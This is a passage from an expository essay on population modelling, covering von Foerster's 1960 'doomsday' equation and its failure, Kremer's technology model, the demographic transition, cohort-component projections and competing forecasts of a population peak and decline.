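These two figures do not match. The world had only about 2.1 billion people in 1930, so the rule, applied as described, would give 2.1 billion. Prickly Paradigm Press's *The Technosphere and Human Population in the Anthropocene* gives 2.5 billion as the population of 1950, just after the rising phase ended. The answer also depends on ending the phase in 1949. The growth rate actually peaked in 1962–63, and a phase that ran up to that peak would have given about 3.2 billion, the population at the time.

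A more basic problem is that the rule uses no measurement of soil, water, forests, fisheries or fuel. A peak in the growth rate shows when births exceeded deaths by the largest share of the population, and a population can grow quickly while it uses up what it lives on. The reindeer of St Matthew Island were still increasing by 28 per cent a year when they passed the grazing limit that Klein cited. In 1930 people were already burning more than a billion tonnes of coal a year, so even that population was using up a finite stock of fuel. In a population that grew logistically, growth per head would be highest at the start, so the rule would set the sustainable number close to zero.

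The paper supports the 2.47 billion with two other estimates. One is an economic calculation that 3.3 billion people could live in comfort, which the paper calls remarkably close, although it is a third higher. The other does measure resources. Humanity's ecological footprint is about 1.7 Earths, and the paper sets a target of 0.5 Earths, which makes the present population of 8 billion 3.4 times too large and gives an estimate of 2.35 billion. This close match depends on the chosen target, since a target of 0.7 Earths would give 3.3 billion.

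When Haubrock objected that such targets depend on values, the authors agreed that any sustainable carrying capacity does. They added that the exact target does not affect their conclusion, because any target below one Earth implies too many people. That is correct if one accepts the footprint accounts and today's average consumption. But the conclusion then rests on the footprint, with all the difficulties of converting carbon into hectares of forest, and the population curve adds no support. The authors also denied taking a normative position, although their paper states that a world at the sustainable level "is better than" one at the maximum.

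Haubrock thought the title overstated the evidence. The authors defended it by saying that it refers to sustainable carrying capacity, not a fixed physical limit. The headline of Flinders University's press release for the paper, *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), omitted that qualification. A 2024 preprint of the same analysis had a narrower title, *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s*. That title is much closer to what a series of population figures can show, except for its suggestion that having more people caused the earlier acceleration.

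## How hockey-stick extrapolation goes wrong, and the doomsday equation of 1960

In hockey-stick extrapolation, a forecaster finds a law that describes past growth and extends it beyond the conditions that produced that growth, leaving out the factors that would slow it. The equation therefore has no ceiling, whereas Pearl and Reed's had one that was too low.

Extending a trend is often reasonable. A town that has grown by 2 per cent a year for decades will probably grow by about 2 per cent next year, because housing, jobs and the number of young adults change slowly. In the earlier example, assuming the same rate for 350 years turned 2 million people into 2.1 billion. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but a trend is evidence about the future only while its causes are likely to last.

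### How forecasters leave out the brake

Forecasters sometimes treat a growth rate as constant when it is already falling. In 1970 the world had 3.7 billion people and was growing by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate it would have had 10 billion in 2020, about 2 billion more than it did. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, but the yearly increase in numbers went on rising until the late 1980s, so the change did not show on a chart of the total.

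A forecaster can also get the present growth rate right but miss a feedback, an effect of growth that changes later growth. In 1963, someone who extended the recent growth of the reindeer herd on St Matthew Island would have expected about 12,600 animals by 1966, but Klein found 42 that year. An equation that includes only the number of reindeer leaves out the lichen they were destroying.

A close fit to past data makes these mistakes more persuasive, though it may prove very little. The factor that will eventually stop the growth can be too weak to measure during the years the data cover. In the earlier worked example, the exponential matched the logistic population for 20 years but was more than five times too high by year 150.

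Business plans often forecast a steep rise when there is no growth to extrapolate. Suppose a company's division has sold $100 million of goods a year for three years, and its managers forecast one more flat year followed by growth of 30 per cent a year. McKinsey's *Hockey stick dreams, hairy back reality* attributes such plans to the way companies allocate money. Managers who compete for a budget expect their rivals to promise a sharp upturn, so they promise one too. If the company demands a return of 15 per cent, a remarkable number of proposals promise slightly more than that. When the upturn fails to arrive, next year's plan moves it back a year. If a decade of these plans is drawn on one chart, the forecasts curl up from the flat line of actual sales like hairs on a back, which explains the paper's title.

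The economist Robin Hanson warned against hockey-stick plans in a 2008 blog post. *Beware Hockey Stick Plans* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises the objection that growth models of this shape have almost never come true, so some part of the reasoning is probably wrong. That does not identify the faulty step, and a few companies do take off. But it gives an investor good reason to ask why the upturn should come next year when it failed to come after the last five plans.

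### Growth that speeds up as numbers rise

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Their paper is harder to dismiss than a hopeful business plan, because they knew the logistic equation, gave a reason for rejecting it and tested their alternative on nearly 2,000 years of population estimates.

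They accepted that the logistic curve described fruit flies in bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Such creatures compete, so each additional one makes life harder for the others. People can talk to each other and form coalitions. If everyone cooperated closely enough, von Foerster and colleagues argued, humanity would resemble a single player in a game against nature, and each new member might make that player stronger. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with the population N:

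growth rate per head = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that they would estimate from data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

To solve this, divide both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrate. The result is that N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line as time passes. A falling straight line must reach zero at some date, and if t₀ is that date, then

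N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k) × (t₀ − t)

Rearranging gives the population:

N = C / (t₀ − t)^k

where C combines the two constants and equals (k/a₀)^k. As t approaches t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. Growth of this kind, whose percentage rate rises with size so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, is hyperbolic.

The case k = 1 shows why the date is finite. A population of 1 million whose growth rate is 1 per cent a year for every million inhabitants reaches 2 million after 50 years. It is then growing by 2 per cent a year, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. The doubling times add up to 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ..., which never exceeds 100 years, so the population passes every finite number before year 100. An exponential that started at the same size and the same 1 per cent would have reached only 2.7 million by year 100. Cohen's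 model of carrying capacity behaved the same way in the example where every newcomer created two places.

### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

Von Foerster and colleagues collected estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

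In this formula, t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate per head is almost exactly proportional to the population. The doubling time is always about half the time left before the final date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that, by the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

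The fit was typically off by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. 2026.87 falls in mid-November. According to a *Science* news story reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), *The New York Times* reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. "It was a joke," Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

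The paper makes the extrapolation sound short. It calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that its own forecast extends only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. But that percentage measures the extrapolation in years, not in population doublings. The formula has the population doubling fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

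Later estimates also fit the formula less well than the original 24 did. *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) averages figures from nine sources. Its mean for the year 1 is 214 million people, while the formula gives 95 million. For the year 1000, the figures are 281 million and 187 million. By 1900 the gap is only about 10 per cent, so over those nineteen centuries the formula has the population growing about twice as much as it probably did. Taagepera's averages also show no growth between the years 1 and 400, which is hard to reconcile with a steady gain from cooperation.

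### Ahead of schedule

The paper annoyed demographers, who saw it as a provocation by outsiders. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, including a letter from the demographer Ansley Coale. One objection was that a population could not double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This proves the formula must fail, but only shortly before its doomsday date, because its doubling time stays above nine months until 2025.

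The birth rate gives a tighter limit. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) puts it at 32 births per 1,000 people in 1960. If nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.2 per cent a year at that rate, and the formula's growth rate passes 3.2 per cent in 1996. After that, the birth rate would have had to keep rising to match the formula, even with no deaths. Yet growth had accelerated in the previous decades mainly because death rates fell, and they cannot fall below zero. A reader could have worked this out in 1960 without knowing anything about food, land or contraception.

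In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn dismissed the paper in *Science*. He expected its forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The table, which compares the formula with current United Nations estimates, shows that he was wrong about that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the previous decade | Actual yearly growth |
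|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), says the real population fell below the predicted one in about 1993, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday.

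Two follow-ups in *Science*, the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), found more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. They were right about the total, but the theory concerned the growth rate, which was already falling when the theory required it to rise. The population's lead over the formula peaked at about 13 per cent in the mid-1970s. By 1987 it had shrunk to about 8 per cent, because the population was growing by 1.8 per cent a year instead of the 2.5 per cent the formula required. Dividing the yearly increase by the population would have shown the theory failing well before the population fell below the predicted total.

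Population totals can mislead in a later period too. Hart points out that the world took 48 years to go from 2 to 4 billion people, and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. He jokes that growth has slowed to "merely exponential". The two doublings look exponential because the average growth rate was the same in both periods, but the rate rose to about 2 per cent during the first and fell below 1 per cent by the end of the second.

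The actual population was about 8.3 billion by the autumn of 2026, as DeGeurin reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, and the other constants are unchanged, the formula still gives 33 billion people for November 2026.

### What the data before 1900 could not show

The 1960 paper was one of several. The Frenchman André de Cailleux noticed in 1951 that world population fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve, and between 1958 and 1979 other researchers repeatedly rediscovered or confirmed the pattern, with final dates between 2005 and 2027. Taagepera remarks that this was just when the population began to fall visibly short of it. He thinks the dates came out too late because the researchers had included figures from after 1900, when growth had already begun to drop behind the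 older trend. Using only the years from 400 to 1900, he gets

P = 34.3 × 10^9 / (1980 − t)^0.70

where P is the population. This curve stays within 5 per cent of the estimates except around 1200 to 1400, which includes the Black Death, and in 1850. It reaches infinity in 1980. A different choice of period therefore moves doomsday by 47 years, although von Foerster and colleagues gave it a margin of 5.5. Their margin measured how far the points scattered around one curve. It took no account of the possibility that the law had changed partway through the data, or would change later.

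Taagepera's result also bears on a later judgement of the equation. In *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall called its failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances. The 1950s and 1960s were exceptional, with death rates falling fast and birth rates still high. But the acceleration was much older, and a forecaster using only data from before the twentieth century would have predicted an even earlier doomsday. If the circumstances were exceptional, they had been so for centuries, and people living through them could not easily have recognised this.

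Could a forecaster in 1900 have found the missing brake in the figures? The logistic equation's brake, with a ceiling of 10 billion, would have slowed growth by only a tenth when the population was 1 billion. Taagepera uses another formula, which he can write directly as a function of time:

P = 3.83 × 10^9 / [ln(1.28 + e^((1980 − t)/22.9))]^0.70

Long before 1980, the exponential term is so large that the 1.28 makes no difference. The logarithm is then (1980 − t)/22.9, and the formula is the same hyperbola as before. Long after 1980, the exponential term shrinks toward zero, the logarithm approaches ln 1.28, and the population levels off at 10.2 billion.

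| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | With a ceiling (billions) | Average estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1900 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| 1950 | 3.17 | 2.75 | 2.53 |
| 1970 | 6.84 | 3.73 | 3.67 |
| 1980 | infinite | 4.39 | 4.44 |

Up to 1900, the two curves never differ by much more than 0.8 per cent, while the historical estimates differ from their average by up to 13 per cent. So no statistical method could have used those estimates to choose between an infinite population in 1980 and one that levels off at 10 billion. The ceiling of 10.2 billion also calls for caution, and Taagepera himself warns that projecting an upper limit from early growth can go badly wrong.

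### Forecast or warning?

The paper's subtitle says that the population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". This condition makes doomsday a projection, as demographers use the word. "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", the authors' reply to their critics in *Science* in April 1962, made the same argument.

Much of the paper is playful. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot run their formula backwards and find that the population was one about 200 billion years ago, so the first human lived then. They note that this is far longer than astronomers then estimated the universe had existed. They tell pessimists not to worry about famine, because technology has always kept up with the number of people to feed, and write that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death."

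The last, more serious part of the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues thought the exact level mattered less than finding a way to keep it constant. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the control would have to act on births. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to a little more than two children per family, and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The proposals they mentioned included laws, heavy taxes on larger families, and space travel, though they regretted that the travellers could not be given a permit to return.

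Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, complains that Birchenall took the paper too literally. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with an unchanging law was hopeless, and to urge people to limit their numbers before finite resources forced them to. MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, doesn't think the authors believed humanity would end on the predicted date. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) interprets the paper as a joke meant to show that a doubling time approaching zero means some fundamental change must be coming.

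Rocha's testimony is valuable, but it is a friend's recollection of conversations held long after 1960. It also goes beyond the text by crediting von Foerster with the view that predictions from past data fail for adaptive systems. The paper itself relies on past data when it concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology, having kept pace for 100 generations, will do so for at least three more. That conclusion may also be satire, but readers in 1960 could not be sure.

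Cohen criticizes von Foerster because he "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does have no term for choice, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, whose last page says that families will have to become smaller. Von Foerster and his co-authors don't seem to have expected couples in most countries to do this without a peoplo-stat. According to Hart, women now have 2.2 children on average instead of five, and the birth rate has halved to 16 per 1,000. The paper had asked for that reduction, but the population is still growing, partly because death rates have fallen too.

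On balance, the date was a warning. The subtitle, the birthday, the peoplo-stat and the choice of an outcome that nobody could believe in all make more sense that way. But von Foerster and colleagues also hypothesized that among creatures able to communicate, larger numbers bring faster growth per head. That hypothesis doesn't fit the last sixty years, however one reads the paper's tone. Since the 1960s the population has more than doubled and communication has become far easier, while the growth rate per head has fallen by more than half.

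### Kremer's economic version

Von Foerster and colleagues never said how cooperation raises the growth rate. Taagepera describes a model from the 1970s that fills the gap with technology, in a broad sense that includes skill at organising people. More people produce more innovators, and better technology lets more people live. If T is the level of technology, P the population, and k, h, n and m are constants, then

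dP/dt = k × Tⁿ × P

dT/dt = h × Pᵐ × T

Population (P) and technology (T) each raise the other's percentage growth rate. Eliminating T makes population growth per head proportional to Pᵐ, so growth is again hyperbolic. When m is 1, technology advances in proportion to the number of potential inventors. Taagepera's curve for the years 400 to 1900 requires an m of 1.43, and he suggests that a value above 1 would make sense if inventors benefit from contact with one another.

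The economist Michael Kremer gave the argument a firmer basis in 1993. He assumed a fixed amount of land, so that output rises less than in proportion to the number of workers:

output = A × N^α

Here A is the level of technology and α is between 0 and 1. Output per head is A × N^(α − 1), which falls as more people share the land. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that whenever people have more than they need to subsist, the population grows until they no longer do. Every improvement in technology therefore eventually increases the population and leaves output per head unchanged. If α is one half, a 1 per cent improvement supports 2 per cent more people at the same standard of living.

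The other half of the loop depends on people being able to share an idea without using it up. A million farmers can use the same plough design. A world with twice as many people should have twice as many inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Kremer therefore made the growth rate of A proportional to N. Since the growth rate of N is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α, it is also proportional to N, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

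Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve to world totals. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent faster, the largest region should have pulled ahead over the thousands of years without contact. By 1500, as he expected, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. This is a better test than a good fit because it compares separate populations over the same period. But it has only a handful of cases, and the regions differed in more than population, including which plants and animals people could domesticate.

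Both halves of the loop have weakened. If technology still advanced in proportion to population, it would have advanced about twice as fast in 2022 as in 1974, when there were half as many people. But productivity in rich countries grew more slowly for most of that period than in the 1950s and 1960s. More people may still produce more ideas, but evidently not in simple proportion.

The larger change was in how technology affected population. Taagepera attributes the slowdown in population growth to the approach of a ceiling, and interprets the 22.9 years in his formula as the time newborns take to grow up and need a full share of resources. But death rates were falling, which is evidence against scarcity as the cause. Kremer explains the slowdown without a ceiling. In his fuller model, population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are richer, because they have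 fewer children. With α at one half, a 1 per cent improvement in technology once raised population by 2 per cent, with no lasting gain in income. When births stop responding to income, the same improvement raises everyone's income by 1 per cent and leaves population unchanged.

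## Why human population growth slowed, and why a peak is not a plateau

World population growth slowed because women began to have fewer children. This is part of the demographic transition, the shift from many births and many deaths to few of both. Death rates fall first and birth rates follow, often decades later, so the population grows fast in between. Growth then slows in a way that can look like the upper half of a logistic curve, but nothing in the transition makes births and deaths balance afterwards. Most current projections show the population peaking and then shrinking.

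### Deaths fall first, births later

Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so it grows by 0.2 per cent a year. Clean water and vaccines then cut deaths to 15 while births stay at 40. Growth rises to 2.5 per cent a year, which would double the population in 28 years. When births also fall to 15, growth stops.

A chart of this country's population would show an S-curve, but its height would depend on how long births took to fall after deaths did. If growth averages 1.5 per cent a year for a century, the population ends up 4.4 times as large. If births take another 50 years to fall, it ends up 9.3 times as large on the same land.

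Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, date the change using birth and death rates for 186 countries over more than 250 years. To each rate they fit a line that is flat, falls, then flattens again. In Great Britain the death rate began to fall around 1793 and the birth rate around 1884. Brazil's birth rate began to fall only in 1956, but it dropped faster, by 0.58 points a year compared with 0.36 in Britain. Ethiopia's birth rate began to fall in 1994. Countries that started before 1870 took more than 150 years on average to complete the fall in births, while those that started between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. The later average leaves out countries that have not finished, but a measure of speed that includes them shows the same acceleration.

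In one country after another, death rates fell first and birth rates fell later. World population growth therefore climbed to just over 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and has since dropped below 1 per cent.

Demographers use total fertility to separate the number of children women have from the number of women. It is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and, at each age, had children at the current rate for women of that age. If women in their twenties had 8 births a year per 100 women, women in their thirties had 7, and no one else had any, total fertility would be 10 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.07, or 1.5. According to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, the world's total fertility began to fall after 1965 and has gone from 5 children per woman to about 2.2.

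Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman at which each generation replaces itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women must average 2.05 children to have one daughter each. Where 2 per cent of girls die before they can have children, the number rises to about 2.1. If a fifth of girls died, it would be nearly 2.6.

### Did scarcity bring births down?

In the logistic equation, growth slows because each extra person leaves less room for everyone else. Births fell under nearly the opposite conditions. Since the 1960s, people have on average become richer and better schooled, and far fewer of their children die. Each change gives couples a reason to have smaller families. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to get the family they want. Schooling makes a child more expensive, and parents who could earn good wages give up more income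 when they spend time on children. According to the US National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the immediate cause was contraception, which married couples typically took up in their late twenties or thirties, when they had several children and wanted no more.

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that birth rates usually started falling only after some development. This is evidence against the idea that poverty forced couples to stop having children, because the fall should then have started where people were poorest. They group countries by when the fall began. In every group that started before 1990, income per head at the start averaged between about $1,800 and $2,900 in 2011 dollars. Countries that started later averaged about $1,400. The lower figure fits the view that family planning programmes and new ideas about family size mattered more by then, although the data do not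 identify the cause.

Income alone poorly predicts when births began to fall in a country. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, a model using only income scores 0.08. Adding the number of countries where births had already begun to fall raises the score to 0.36. Countries that are nearby and have similar languages have the strongest effect, which suggests that people copied the small families they heard about. But neighbouring countries also tend to build schools and clinics at about the same time, so their births could have fallen together without any copying.

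Crowding may still have contributed, since high rents for small flats give couples a reason to stop at one child. In its world population projections, the Global Burden of Disease project predicts fertility from women's schooling, access to contraception, child mortality and population density in habitable areas. Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, which are among the most crowded places in the world, all had fewer than 1.2 children per woman in 2006, and fertility there was even lower 15 years later.

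Population density explains fertility poorly in other countries. Nigeria has more than ten times as many people per square kilometre as Finland, and more than three times as many children per woman. National averages don't show how crowded cities are, but Nigeria has very crowded cities too. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) also calls the effect of housing costs ambiguous, because high prices make owners richer and renters poorer.

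A better test is what happens when crowding eases. If a lack of room had pushed births down, they should recover as the population shrinks, just as growth resumes in a logistic population that drops below its ceiling. Japan's population has been shrinking for more than a decade, and the country has millions of empty homes. Its fertility rose for a while after 2006, but by 2021 it was back near its 2006 level. Many of the empty homes are far from the jobs in Tokyo, so housing may still affect births. Crowding probably does lower births in expensive cities, but it is a weak explanation for a fall that has reached nearly every country.

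Rising incomes do not fully explain the fall in fertility either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the recent fall has taken place outside the rich countries, and among women with little money or schooling. They think none of the usual explanations can account for this. They conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to raise a third child and easier to have none, though this is difficult to test. But they are right that small changes in behaviour are enough to lower fertility substantially. If half of all women have one child fewer than they otherwise would, average fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

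### Projecting people by age

Demographers now project populations with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of men and women of each age, work out how many will survive to the next age, add the births expected from women of childbearing age, add immigrants and subtract emigrants. Then they repeat this for the next year. The economist Edwin Cannan used an early version for England and Wales in 1895, and Pascal Whelpton applied the method to the United States in 1928.

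The table shows this for an imaginary country without migration, where everyone lives to 90 and has children at about 30. Each generation is twice as large as the one before until fertility suddenly drops to 1.5. Populations are in millions. The last column shows the total if fertility had dropped only to the replacement level of 2.1.

| Year | Aged 0–29 | Aged 30–59 | Aged 60–89 | Total at 1.5 | Total at 2.1 |
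|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| 90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

At replacement fertility the population still grows by 71 per cent, because the 4 million young people grow up and have 4 million children, while only 1 million old people die in the first 30 years. Demographers call this population momentum. Even at 1.5 children per woman, the population grows by more than a quarter before it falls. According to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*, momentum is the main reason the world's population is still growing, although more than two thirds of people live in countries with fertility below replacement.

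A logistic curve fitted to population totals cannot take account of momentum, because it does not distinguish between populations of the same size with different age structures. Suppose two countries each have 7 million people. In the first, 4 million are young. In the second, 1 million are young, 2 million are middle-aged and 4 million are old. At replacement fertility, the first grows to 12 million in 60 years, while the second shrinks to 3 million.

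The cohort-component method replaced curve fitting largely because it lets forecasters tell such countries apart. It also keeps births, deaths and migration separate, so forecasters can see which one they got wrong, whereas Pearl and Reed could only fit a new ceiling. And it uses what demographers already know, since almost everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is already alive. This advantage fades with time, because most of the people alive in 2100 have not been born yet. Forecasters also have to supply the future birth rates, and if those are wrong, so is the projection. American forecasters were already using the method when they failed to foresee the baby boom.

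### Three projections and where fertility stops falling

The main official projection is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the UN still lists as its latest edition. It projects that the population will rise from about 8.3 billion today to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In a paper published in August 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, summarises projections to 2300 by its researcher Samir KC, which the institute published in November 2026.

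| Projection | Peak | Assumption about fertility |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | World average of 1.8 by 2100; countries past their peak recover to 1.4 on average |
| KC, central scenario | About 10.1 billion, around 2080 | All countries gradually converge on 1.75 after 2100 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion, 2056 | A small rebound at most; about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe |

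The United Nations expects very low fertility to recover because its model includes a recovery. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a country has completed its transition, the model pulls fertility toward a long-run level, closing part of the gap each year and adding random variation. If fertility is 1.2, the long-run level is 1.6 and the gap shrinks by 5 per cent a year, fertility would be about 1.4 after 15 years. The modellers first estimated this part of the model using only countries where fertility had risen after the transition. There were 21 of these, 19 of them in Europe.

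Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no such pull. They fitted a model to 236 countries and territories, separating a shared worldwide trend from each country's own. Of the countries' own trends, 219 are downward and none is levelling off. They allow for a small rebound, because measured yearly fertility is temporarily lower while women postpone having children. If every woman eventually has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, measured fertility is about 1.8. It returns to 2 when the postponement ends.

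Most of the gap between the two projections for 2056 must come from poorer countries, where Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to keep falling faster and further. The United Nations projects about 9.8 billion people for that year. If both projections start from the same population today, the lower one needs roughly 27 million fewer births a year, about a fifth of the present number. China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union together have fewer than 15 million births a year, so even a 20 per cent recovery from their very low fertility would add less than 3 million. Recovery matters more after the peak, when many more countries will have very low fertility.

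### The recovery that didn't last

Evidence from the past thirty years counts against a lasting recovery in fertility. Ciganda and colleagues found 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, which seemed to support the United Nations' expectation of a recovery. But 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

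The researchers also ran the United Nations' model on data that ended in 1995, 2000 and 2006, and compared its fertility forecasts with what happened over the next 15 years. For populations that started below 1.5 children per woman, the forecasts were too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years. For those that started between 1.5 and 2.1, about 20 per cent of the later figures fell below the forecast range, when only 10 per cent should have. For populations at or above replacement, the forecasts were slightly too low. The model has tended to forecast that fertility would level off or recover in the places where it kept falling.

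For decades, demographers expected one region after another to settle at a little over two children per woman, as *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* (Eberstadt and Norrick, 2026) recalls. Under that assumption, a population projection levels off much as a logistic curve does. United Nations projections have since moved away from it. The 2019 edition had the population reaching 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing (Our World in Data, 2024). The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved the peak to 2084. The United Nations now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

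None of this shows that fertility will keep falling without limit. Ciganda and colleagues trained a small neural network only on past fertility figures, with no assumption about recovery. It was about as accurate as the United Nations' model overall and more accurate where fertility was very low. Its forecasts show a slight rise in the countries with the lowest fertility and further falls in those just above 1.5. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 were below 1.5 in 2023. The network's forecast for 2038 is 58, while the United Nations expects 42. The network's forecasts cover only 15 years, but they give little support to either a return to 2.1 or a general collapse toward 1.

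### After the peak

At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 1.5/2.1, or about 71 per cent, of the size of the one before. After g generations at a constant fertility F, a population that started at N₀ is

N = N₀ × (F/2.1)^g

Starting from 9 billion, this gives 6.4 billion after one generation, then 4.6, 3.3 and 2.3 billion after four generations, or about 120 years. The population shrinks exponentially, by about 1.1 per cent a year, and halves roughly every 62 years. The formula ignores momentum, so an actual decline would start later, but it would proceed at this pace once the age groups had adjusted.

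| Children per woman | Each generation compared with the last | 9 billion after four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 57% | 1.0 billion |
| 1.5 | 71% | 2.3 billion |
| 1.75 | 83% | 4.3 billion |
| 2.0 | 95% | 7.4 billion |
| 2.1 | 100% | 9.0 billion |
| 2.3 | 110% | 13.0 billion |

In the long run, world population stays level only if fertility stays at replacement, about 2.1 children per woman. In the logistic equation, a population returns to K, but human fertility has no similar tendency to return to replacement. Couples do not know whether the world average is 2.1, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to that level. The logistic curve can rise to K or fall to it from above, but it cannot rise to a peak and then keep falling. Bradshaw and colleagues' ceiling of about 12 billion assumes that the falling growth rate will stop at zero,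 but a growth rate that is falling because women have fewer children can fall below zero.

KC (2026), in *Humanity after the peak*, also writes that a population that peaks near the end of this century "does not stabilize at that level". In the central scenario, the population shrinks by only 2.4 per cent between the peak and 2100, so a chart that ends in 2100 appears to show a plateau. It then falls another 58 per cent by 2300, to about 4.2 billion. Two scenarios with lower fertility end near 1 billion, and one with high fertility ends above 15 billion. The highest of the four projections is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300. KC stresses that these are not extinction scenarios. An earlier study, described in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, had a median projection of 7.5 billion for 2300. These figures show how much small differences in fertility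 change population size over two centuries, but they are of little use as forecasts.

The decline could also reverse. Suppose 5 per cent of a population of 9 billion belong to groups that have three children per woman, the rest have 1.5, and all children follow their parents' example. The total falls to 4.1 billion after four generations and then starts to rise, because the groups with larger families now make up nearly half of the population. In practice many children leave such groups or have fewer children than their parents did, which would delay or prevent the rise. Governments might also find a way to make larger families easier, though few have achieved more than a modest increase in births.

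*Long-term population projections* (2024) includes scenarios in which fertility recovers after staying low. Recovery to replacement would eventually stop the decline, but it would not return the population to its earlier size. If fertility stayed at 1.5 children per woman for two generations and then returned to 2.1, a population of 9 billion would level off at about 4.6 billion. After four generations at 1.5, it would level off at about 2.3 billion, even if the Earth could support as many people as before.

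## Logistic models of resources, from fish that regrow to oil that does not

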